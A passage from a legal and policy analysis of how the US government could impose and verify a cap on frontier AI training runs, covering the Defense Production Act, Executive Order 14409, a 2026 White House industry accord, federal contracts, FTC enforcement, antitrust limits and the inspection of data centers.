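An allotment has to use a unit that officials can count. The chips in the earlier example perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A developer with chips twice as fast could perform 2 × 10^26 operations with the same allotment of chip-hours, so Commerce would need a conversion table, updated with each new generation of chips.

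A set-aside is easier to defend, because the government would receive the computing power, but it works badly as a cap. If Commerce reserved half of a company's 100,000 chips, the company's training run would pass 10^26 operations after 58 days instead of 29. The government would also need real work for the 50,000 reserved chips and would have to pay for their use, which would cost $2.4 million a day at $2 per chip-hour.

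Commerce could also direct suppliers to stop delivering chips to a developer that had reached its limit. An import license under IEEPA would not cover chips made in Arizona or chips already installed. The order to suppliers could cover the former, and a companion order on facilities could cover the latter. The act also forbids hoarding materials that the president has designated as scarce, a power Trump used for medical supplies in March 2020. The hoarding ban would not help much here, because an AI company buys chips to run them.

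A limit on electricity would be easy to monitor because every data center already has a meter. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a run of 69 million chip-hours would use about 97 million kilowatt-hours. But a meter does not show whether the power went to training a new model or to answering customers' questions, so a limit strict enough to stop the training could also shut down the company's public service.

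The law on electricity is also less favorable. Congress designated energy as a "strategic and critical material" in the DPA, but added that the designation gives the president no new authority for the mandatory allocation of electricity. The Energy Department would have to rely on the general allocation power, and the company would cite this limit as a sign that Congress was wary of rationing electricity.

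### Korean War rationing and later uses

The government used the Defense Production Act to restrain civilian business during the Korean War. In October 1950, about seven weeks after Congress passed the act, the National Production Authority, an agency in the Commerce Department, banned new construction of places of amusement such as bowling alleys and racetracks. From mid-1951 it rationed steel, copper and aluminum through the Controlled Materials Plan. Defense programs had first claim on the metal. Civilian manufacturers received quarterly allotments from the rest, and any that used up their allotment had to wait for the next quarter.

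These orders show that Title I can stop an American company from doing something lawful on its own property, but they were meant to free materials for someone else. Steel that did not go into a bowling alley could go into a tank. If a developer stops a training run at the cap and its chips sit idle, the armed forces gain nothing and might have wanted the larger model.

Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites this finding from research by James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces. Baker described the power's broad wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

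The most useful recent example is an allocation order that the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued in April 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic. It barred companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without the agency's approval and, after extensions, lasted more than a year. The order restricted private sales, but it too did so to keep scarce goods for people who needed them.

A president relying on these precedents would therefore do better to redirect computing power than to forbid its use. For example, Commerce could direct companies to divert chips from training runs above the cap to cyber defense or to the government's testing of new models. This would still stop the training runs, and the order would resemble those from 1950 and 2020 much more closely.

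### Hegseth's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic give the Pentagon wider use of its model Claude. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those restrictions, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned that the government would use the DPA to compel the company if it did not agree by Friday.

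Rozenshtein wrote the next day that Hegseth probably meant Title I, and that the legality of the demand depended on what exactly the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale, and the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions were part of what it sold, so an unrestricted Claude was a product it didn't offer to anyone. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards, that would look much more like a demand for a new product.

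Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that they can force a company to accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make. Baker reads the act more narrowly, arguing that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant this power. Commerce's regulations give this view some support, since they let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

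Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had already studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither side's argument about the contractual restrictions was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed that the question was open but thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

No DPA order followed. The administration moved to cut Anthropic out of government business instead, so no court had to choose between these readings.

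### What changes when the demand is to stop

Anthropic's best argument in February would not help a company under a training cap. The cap would not require the company to make any product, let alone a new one, so Baker's narrow reading of compelled contracts would not apply. A company can reject a rated order for something it does not supply, but that rule does not cover allocation orders. The president's power to set conditions, however, would help the government in both cases.

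The company would argue instead that a cap on using chips does not "allocate" them. Allocating chips means deciding who gets them or what they are used for, and a cap that leaves them idle arguably does neither. The government would reply that an allotment for one use has always implied a limit on that use, and that its regulations have long provided for orders to refrain from certain actions.

The government and the company would also disagree about the meaning of "national defense". The act's definition includes protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The government could argue that a model able to break into such systems threatens them, and cite the break-ins of 2026. After *Massachusetts v. EPA*, this is a safer reason than the promise to China. The company would answer that Congress meant to have infrastructure supplied and repaired, and would invoke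 the major questions doctrine.

If the cap counts as control of the civilian market in chips, the findings on scarcity would require the president to say that the national defense urgently needs more advanced chips, while ordering companies to leave some of theirs unused. Rozenshtein noticed a similar contradiction in February, when Hegseth called Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and also threatened to compel it to supply the military. An order that diverted the chips to defense work would avoid the contradiction.

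Title I is a better basis than IEEPA for an order about a purely domestic training run, because Congress clearly gave the president power over domestic facilities. A diversion order that served a real defense use would have a fair chance in court. A flat cap would be a much closer case, which the government might lose.

The government may not need to go to court. Baker observed that a power can be useful just by being available, since a company may agree to a demand to avoid a formal order. However, Anthropic held out in February against a threat with real legal support, and a company that thought a training run was worth billions of dollars might do the same.

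### When the act expires

Congress has always given the DPA an expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The more recent lapse lasted from September 30, 2025, when most of the act expired, until November 12, when Trump signed a stopgap spending law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). That law extended the act to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense law then extended it to September 30, 2026.

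Congress has since extended the act by only ten more weeks. Another stopgap law moved the expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law was signed on September 2. In late November, lawmakers were discussing yet another stopgap, according to Rosenberg's (2026) *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*. It could extend the act again, but Congress does not appear to have passed an extension by December 5, six days before Title I was due to expire.

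Under the act, a lapse does not affect "any contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation entered into" beforehand. Haynes Boone explains that companies therefore had to keep performing their existing rated contracts in October 2025, while agencies could not award new ones. The protection from lawsuits also survives a lapse, so a customer could not win damages from a company for delays caused by a DPA order.

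An allocation order probably would not survive in the same way. The words "entered into" describe a contract but fit an allocation order badly, because Commerce imposes the order on the company. The government could still prosecute violations from before the lapse, because another federal statute preserves penalties under temporary laws after they expire. But if the order lapsed with Title I, a company could lawfully resume training the next day.

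Even a short lapse in the act could defeat a cap. The 2025 lapse lasted about six weeks, longer than the 29-day run in the earlier example. A company could prepare such a run in advance, start when the act expired and finish before Congress renewed it. Officials who expected a lapse could ask companies to sign commitments to respect the cap, since there is a stronger argument that a signed commitment would survive. But a company that wanted to exceed the cap would have little reason to sign.

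### The bill to renew and narrow Title I

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would end the repeated short extensions by renewing the DPA until September 30, 2031, but it would also narrow Title I in ways that matter for a training cap.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, would remove the words "or appropriate", so the president could use the main Title I powers only when "necessary" to promote the national defense. A company could then argue that a cap was unnecessary because testing or better security would deal with the danger.

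The bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a condition on using Title I, but the introduced text puts the requirement in the subsection on the civilian market, which suggests that ordinary rated orders would not need an emergency. A president could probably meet the condition by declaring an emergency over advanced AI, since the bill, unlike IEEPA, does not require the threat to come from abroad.

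The time limit would be a more serious obstacle. The president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for no more than one year. He or she could extend that by up to 180 days, but only after personally reporting to Congress that the extension was essential. That would be long enough for a temporary pause, but not for an agreement lasting several years. Because the limit refers only to a "material", the government would have a reason to write its order to cover data centers and cloud services instead of chips.

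The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on April 15, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, no senator had introduced a companion bill as of August 13. The stopgap law that Trump signed in September changed only the expiry date.

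## Voluntary accords, contracts and government pressure

A company that agrees to a limit has no order to challenge, so the government does not have to prove that export, emergency or defense production law covers a training run. The Trump administration relied heavily on such cooperation in 2026. But a company can usually drop a voluntary promise at any time, unless the government finds a way to hold the company to it.

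### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI on June 2, 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

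Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days of access would still be within the framework. An agreement with China would need a minimum waiting period, and a test that both governments could see, because Beijing cannot check an American promise against a classified threshold. The tests cover only hacking, so the ability to help someone design a pathogen would not make a model qualify.

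Under section 3(c), nothing in the review scheme authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This means only that the scheme creates no new licensing power, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have. The Commerce Department could therefore require a license under export law for two of Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting Trump's order. Section 5(c) also prevents companies from suing to enforce the order.

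### How voluntary the review is

According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks before Commerce restricted it. Taking part in the review therefore does not guarantee that a developer will avoid an export order. The law firm still thinks staying out is risky because of the threat of sudden export controls.

Later in June, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organizations while officials evaluated security concerns. HSF Kramer cites a June 25 Politico report for this and mentions no formal order. The next day, Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own list of approved organizations. The government was steering both companies toward a similar arrangement, although only Anthropic was under a legal order.

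OpenAI had just seen Commerce restrict a rival's models by letter, with immediate effect, so a request about a release was hard to refuse. A request about a training run would be easier to refuse, because export law does not let Commerce forbid a run in Texas. Officials would have to rely on the DPA, against which the company has reasonable defenses, or on something the company wants from the government.

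HSF Kramer suggests that negotiating may get a company better results than suing. Anthropic waited 18 days for the Commerce Department to lift its restrictions, and few lawsuits end that quickly. But Anthropic never challenged the order in court, so officials could make the same threat to another developer.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

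The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up for their most advanced models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
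- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of these terms limits what a company may build or how soon it may release a model. An international agreement might need a duty to report incidents to the government, which the accord does not create because the reports go to the company's own directors. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

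No legal penalty backs the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and promised to name an overseer. Neither the committee nor the overseer could fine a company unless a statute granted that power.

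The outside audit comes closest to real supervision, but two people in the auditing business criticize it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers would probably profit from such rules, but the weakness they describe is real, because without a common standard a developer can look for a lenient auditor.

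### Writing a limit into a federal contract

A contract can turn a promise into a legal duty without a new law. Suppose the Pentagon buys a model on the condition that the seller keeps all its training runs below 10^26 operations for two years and lets officials check. If the seller broke this condition, the Pentagon could cancel the contract and might be able to bar the seller from future ones.

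Lying about compliance would be riskier still. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows about the fraud can bring the case and keep part of the money recovered. This could help enforce a training cap, since employees are most likely to know about a hidden training run.

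A 1949 law lets the president set policies that make federal purchasing more economical and efficient. President Carter used this law in 1978 to enforce wage and price standards that were officially voluntary. Companies that broke them could not get federal contracts worth more than $5 million. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld the policy, reasoning that restraint on wages and prices would probably save the government money. A president could try to make compliance with the White House accord a condition of federal contracts in the same way.

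More recent courts have been less willing to uphold conditions on contractors. In 2021, President Biden required federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Several appeals courts ruled against the requirement, partly because they thought it had too little to do with purchasing. A training cap would have a similar problem, because a smaller model does not obviously save the government money or give it a better product. Requiring the model being sold to pass a safety test would be much easier to defend, since a buyer can normally set standards for what it buys.

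The money may also be too small to influence developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For Anthropic, that is one ten-thousandth of the $2 trillion valuation it hopes for. In February, Anthropic showed that it would risk losing government business rather than accept terms it opposed. The pressure would be greater on SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches to the government.

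Officials have so far sought to use contracts to remove suppliers' restrictions on the government rather than to cap suppliers' training. HSF Kramer describes terms, still only proposed in late June, that would let the government use the AI tools it buys however it chooses.

### When a company breaks a public promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A promise can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Four days later, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them. The same argument would apply to the 2026 accord.

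The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It investigates, and the company often settles by accepting an order, typically lasting 20 years, that legally requires good behavior. Violating the order can lead to large penalties. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

If an AI company violated an order to respect a training cap, the penalty would depend on how a court counted the violations. The maximum was about $53,000 per violation in 2025. If the court counted each day of a 29-day training run as one violation, the maximum would be only about $1.5 million, but it could be billions if the court counted each customer the company had misled.

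The wording of the promise also matters. "We will not train a model above 10^26 operations before 2028" is easy to test, while the accord's statement that companies "should" establish controls sounds more like advice. Even a clear promise has limited value under section 5, because a company can announce that it is abandoning the promise, after which it no longer misleads anyone. The FTC would also have to explain why the size of the next training run matters to a subscriber who uses a chatbot to write emails.

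The FTC has begun looking at AI companies' safety practices. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry could lead to an order like the one Facebook accepted, or end without one.

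An FTC order may not last, either. The agency finalized an order against Rytr, whose AI tool writes reviews, but about a year later, in December 2025, its only two commissioners voted to set the order aside. According to ML Strategies, they said that the order did not fit the White House's AI Action Plan and that there had been no violation.

The FTC's priorities have also changed. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes a July proposal to use section 5 against companies that secretly steer their models' answers toward ideological or other aims. A president who wanted the FTC to enforce a training cap would need commissioners who thought enforcing it was worth the agency's time.

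### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

A company can decide on its own to stop a training run without breaking antitrust law. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. But if OpenAI and Google agreed to stop together, they would be competitors agreeing to limit what they produce, which the Sherman Act of 1890 often forbids. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

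Safety is a poor defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid competitively, arguing that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

The president's approval would not help much either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise gasoline prices. The Court replied that the companies would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme. Trump's signature on the accord therefore does not protect companies that use its regular meetings to agree on a slower pace.

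Companies that coordinate a slowdown risk being sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on September 21 that a new suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at their paying subscribers' expense. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for antitrust permission to coordinate a slowdown.

The administration did not welcome the idea of an antitrust exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a similar complaint, that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competition. Congress had been more open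 earlier in the year, when senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill, at least for a time (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether companies need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already allows some joint safety work. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

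Sharing methods for testing models is probably lawful, but promising rivals not to train models above a certain size is much riskier legally. Companies would have to make that promise if they carried out an international cap by agreement among themselves. A valid government order to each company would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other.

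### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the DPA gives competitors an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. It is permanent, because Congress exempted it from the act's expiry date, so it would still be available if Title I lapsed on December 11, 2026. The procedure has several steps:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official with delegated power, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs.
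2. The official consults the attorney general and the FTC chair, and issues rules for making agreements that the attorney general must approve.
3. The official gives public notice and chairs meetings to draft the agreement. Representatives of the attorney general and the FTC take part, and someone keeps a full transcript.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose.
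5. The agreement can then take effect for up to five years, after which the officials must repeat their findings to renew it.

A company sued under antitrust law can defend itself by proving that it followed these rules and stayed within the agreement. The defense does not protect a company that used the agreement as a cover for breaking antitrust law. In an emergency, section 708 can also protect a company from breach-of-contract claims, such as a customer's suit over a delayed model.

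The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic. It held a public meeting in May 2020 to develop an agreement on medical supplies, and the agreement took effect in August. Companies then needed a detailed plan of action before they could coordinate, and the first plan, on protective equipment, followed in December. Section 708 is therefore too slow to stop a training run that has already begun, but officials could prepare an agreement while negotiating with China.

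Trump invoked the Defense Production Act again in June 2026, for munitions. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that Michael Cadenazzi, an assistant secretary of defense, wanted suppliers to be able to talk about production problems and "essentially collude". He had been pushing for this for nine months.

Both uses were meant to increase supply, as was the statute, which describes agreements that help defend the country through preparedness programs and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". A promise to train smaller models would not expand either. The government could try to present a cap as part of a preparedness program, in which companies would test their models and help protect power grids before building anything more capable. That would be a stretch, although an agreement limited to testing and protection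 would fit the statute reasonably well.

The attorney general would also have to agree that a cap was necessary, which seems unlikely in an administration that called the companies' request "moat-digging". The section gives companies a defense but does not require them to join or stay.

### Outsiders, favorites and threats

A voluntary limit does not cover companies that refuse it. Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models, but neither signed the accord, and a new developer could start next year without signing anything. A company that respected a cap would have a strong reason to leave if an outsider trained a larger model. If the president had made a binding promise to China that all American companies would stay under the cap, one departure could put the United States in breach. A political commitment to seek the companies' cooperation would be safer, but China would value it less.

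Informal arrangements also make it easy for officials to favor some companies over others. The six companies in the accord could write safety standards that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Under Executive Order 14409, officials help choose the partners that get a new model early, which could give those partners an advantage over their competitors. An official could be lenient with a friendly company and strict with a critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the reason.

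Some pressure is illegal. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had allegedly offered to overlook an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not use their power to coerce private companies into suppressing someone's speech. An official who threatened a developer with an export order unless its model stopped criticizing the president would probably violate this rule.

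A demand to limit a training run has less to do with speech, so the company would more likely argue that the agency lacked the power to issue the threatened order. But courts are reluctant to rule on an order before it is issued, and a threat made by telephone may leave no record. Anthropic could get a court ruling on the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk because the Pentagon had taken a formal step.

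## Inspecting private laboratories and data centers

To check whether a company has obeyed a training cap, the American government would have to make the company report its activities, and might also have to send officials into its laboratories and data centers. China would probably want more than American assurances, so foreign or international inspectors might ask for the same access. Existing law gives the president broad power to demand reports and weaker power to enter private facilities, but no clear way to force a company to admit foreign inspectors.

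### Demanding reports under section 705

Section 705 of the DPA grants the broadest existing power to collect information. Under the U.S. Code, the president can require any person to keep records, submit reports and testify under oath, and can inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". BIS, which exercises this power for the Commerce Department, mostly uses it to survey industries. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon launched a survey of about 500 manufacturers on barriers to wider use of 3D printing, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026).

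The information must help the government enforce or administer the DPA. This would be easy to show if the training cap were a DPA allocation order, because officials would be checking whether companies obeyed it. If the cap rested on export controls or a contract, BIS would probably have to present its questions as a study of whether American industry can support the national defense. Officials must also define an inquiry's purpose in advance and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data.

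A company has few grounds for refusing to answer a survey from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under the rules in the bureau's *Industrial Base Surveys*, a confidentiality agreement with a customer doesn't excuse a company from answering, so a cloud company would have to identify a developer that rents its chips if BIS asked. If a company ignores a survey, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. The maximum fine is only $10,000, but anyone who willfully refuses can also go to prison for up to a year. Lying is riskier, because a separate law punishes false statements to federal officials with up to five years in prison.

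Under section 705, the power continues for two years after the DPA expires. However, Congress also listed section 705 among the provisions that expire, so a company could dispute whether the power continues.

### The reporting scheme of 2023 to 2025

President Biden used section 705 to collect information about large training runs. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing powerful models or had very large computing clusters. BIS began with a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

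Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. They would also have had to report any cluster with a fast internal network that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. BIS would then have given each company 30 days to answer questions about its training plans, who held the model weights, how it protected them, and the results of safety tests. BIS wanted to know, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

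Some of these definitions would be useful in a cap. For example, BIS counted fine-tuning as training, although its proposed rule did not explain how to add the stages of a run together.

The timetable was too slow for enforcement. Suppose a company had no large runs planned when its April 15 notice was due, changed its mind on April 20, and finished a 29-day run in May. It would not have had to report the run until July 15, and BIS might not have received detailed answers until mid-August. A cap would need a rule requiring companies to give notice before they start a large run.

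Republican officials and some industry groups questioned whether the order was legal. One objection was that the DPA is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing because safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product, and because BIS had already examined security spending in a 2018 study of a military aircraft's suppliers. They were more troubled by the open-ended duty to report, since earlier surveys had described an industry at a single time. BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. No court appears to have ruled on the scheme, but Rozenshtein thinks the scheme makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all.

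President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule, and the revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports. Section 705 did not change, so a president could restart the scheme with a new order. Trump has not done so. Just Security points out that his June 2026 order on AI does not invoke any existing statute.

### Inspections under export law

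ECRA gives BIS more powers to investigate, but only to enforce export controls. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section lets officials demand books and records from anyone subject to the act, take sworn testimony, and search or seize controlled items. BIS could demand transfer logs from a developer it suspected of sending controlled weights to Singapore, but it would have a much weaker case for demanding the logs of a training run in Texas that involved no export.

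BIS could get around this by making inspections a condition of an export license. It already checks how foreign buyers use American goods, including in China, where its officials need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a company. Since 2022 BIS has threatened to restrict exports to companies whose governments keep blocking these visits. A developer that wanted to send a model to its foreign data centers might accept inspections at home to get a license.

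### When officials need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector wanted to see the back rooms of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. Congress had authorized such inspections, but the Supreme Court ruled that the government still needed a warrant if the owner objected.

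A warrant requirement would make inspecting AI companies slower, though probably not impossible. Officials can get an administrative warrant without evidence that the company broke the law if they show that they chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria. BIS could, for example, plan to visit every data center above a certain size once a year. Section 705 does not mention warrants, but neither did the workplace safety law, under which inspectors have obtained warrants since *Barlow's*.

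Officials can get a company's records more easily than they can enter its buildings. Courts generally enforce an agency's subpoena if the agency has authority over the subject and the request is relevant and reasonably specific. The company can object to a judge before it hands anything over. For enforcing a cap on training, logs showing which chips ran and for how long would usually be more useful than inspecting a building full of identical machines. Officials would have to avoid copying the files of the data center's unrelated customers, since other privacy laws protect many of those files.

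Courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a surprise police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard. It held that the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, that warrantless inspections must be necessary to regulate it, and that the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had put only four industries in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although they had to follow many ordinary regulations.

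Officials who entered an AI laboratory without consent or a warrant would probably lose in court, unless there was an emergency. The government could argue that developing frontier AI is more like selling guns than running a hotel. The Court noted in *Patel* that running a hotel does not in itself pose a clear and significant risk to the public, and it would be harder to say the same of developing AI agents after the break-ins of 2026. But people who open gun shops know that they need a license and may be inspected, whereas AI developers need no federal license to train a model, and the main federal review of their models is voluntary. Section 705 also leaves inspections largely to the president's "discretion", while the *Burger* test requires limits on discretion.

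### How Congress opened private plants to foreign inspectors

The United States has admitted international inspectors to private plants under two arms control agreements. In both cases the Senate approved a treaty and Congress passed a separate law on inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers ordinary chemical plants because many chemicals have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can also be turned into mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 required companies to keep records and report to the government. Inspections of American companies began in 2000.

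Under the U.S. Code, American officials must first ask the plant's owner for consent, which the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. A judge must grant it promptly if officials show, among other things, that the treaty covers the site and that the international inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure.

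The Convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one country requests an inspection of a site in another where it suspects a violation. If the owner of an American site refuses, officials need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. This standard would cause trouble in an AI agreement because China might suspect a secret training run based on intelligence it was unwilling to share, and the American government could then lack the evidence to get a warrant. The president can also refuse any chemical inspection that might threaten national security, and if an AI agreement allowed the same exception, China could use it too.

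The nuclear precedent is the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to nuclear sites and information. The United States signed its version in 1998, but Congress did not pass the law on inspections until December 2006. The law bars IAEA inspectors from using this access at any U.S. location without U.S. government authorization, and requires written notice to the owner. If the owner refuses, officials can get an administrative warrant by showing either evidence that a report was false or incomplete, or a plan based on "specific neutral criteria".

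The Protocol sometimes requires access on two hours' notice or less. In those cases, the U.S. Code lets the government enter without consent or a warrant, but only where doing so is "consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Congress therefore left courts to decide when such entries are legal.

Both laws exclude research data from inspections unless the treaty requires access to it. A similar exclusion would leave a large gap in an AI agreement, because a laboratory could describe its training logs as research data. The agreement would have to specify which records inspectors may see.

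| What an inspection needs | What Congress supplied in 1998 and 2006 | What a president has for AI without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for foreign inspectors to enter | Statutes that authorize visits, with American officials present | The company's consent |
| A way in when the owner refuses | Administrative warrants, with a list of what officials must prove | Section 705, under which American officials could seek a warrant for themselves |
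| A penalty for keeping inspectors out | Civil penalties of up to $25,000 for each day, plus up to a year in prison under the chemical law | A fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison under section 705, if the inspectors are American |
| Protection for trade secrets | Exemptions from public records requests, plus up to five years in prison for leaks under the chemical law | Section 705's ban on disclosure, with up to a year in prison for violating it |
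| Compensation for a leak | A special right to sue the American government under the chemical law | An ordinary claim that the government took private property |

The daily penalty would not deter a large AI company. Keeping inspectors out for an entire 29-day training run would cost at most $725,000, so the threat of prison would be a stronger deterrent.

The chemical law's protection for trade secrets is more valuable. A company can sue the American government if an international inspector leaks its secrets. Once the company makes an initial showing of a leak, the government must disprove it. The government must then try to recover any damages it pays, and foreigners responsible for the leak face sanctions for at least ten years. Congress also barred the government from requiring companies to waive their constitutional rights over these inspections as a condition of a federal contract.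 That ban does not apply to AI, but it suggests that Congress might object if a president used contracts or licenses to get foreign inspectors into AI laboratories.

### Sharing company data with China

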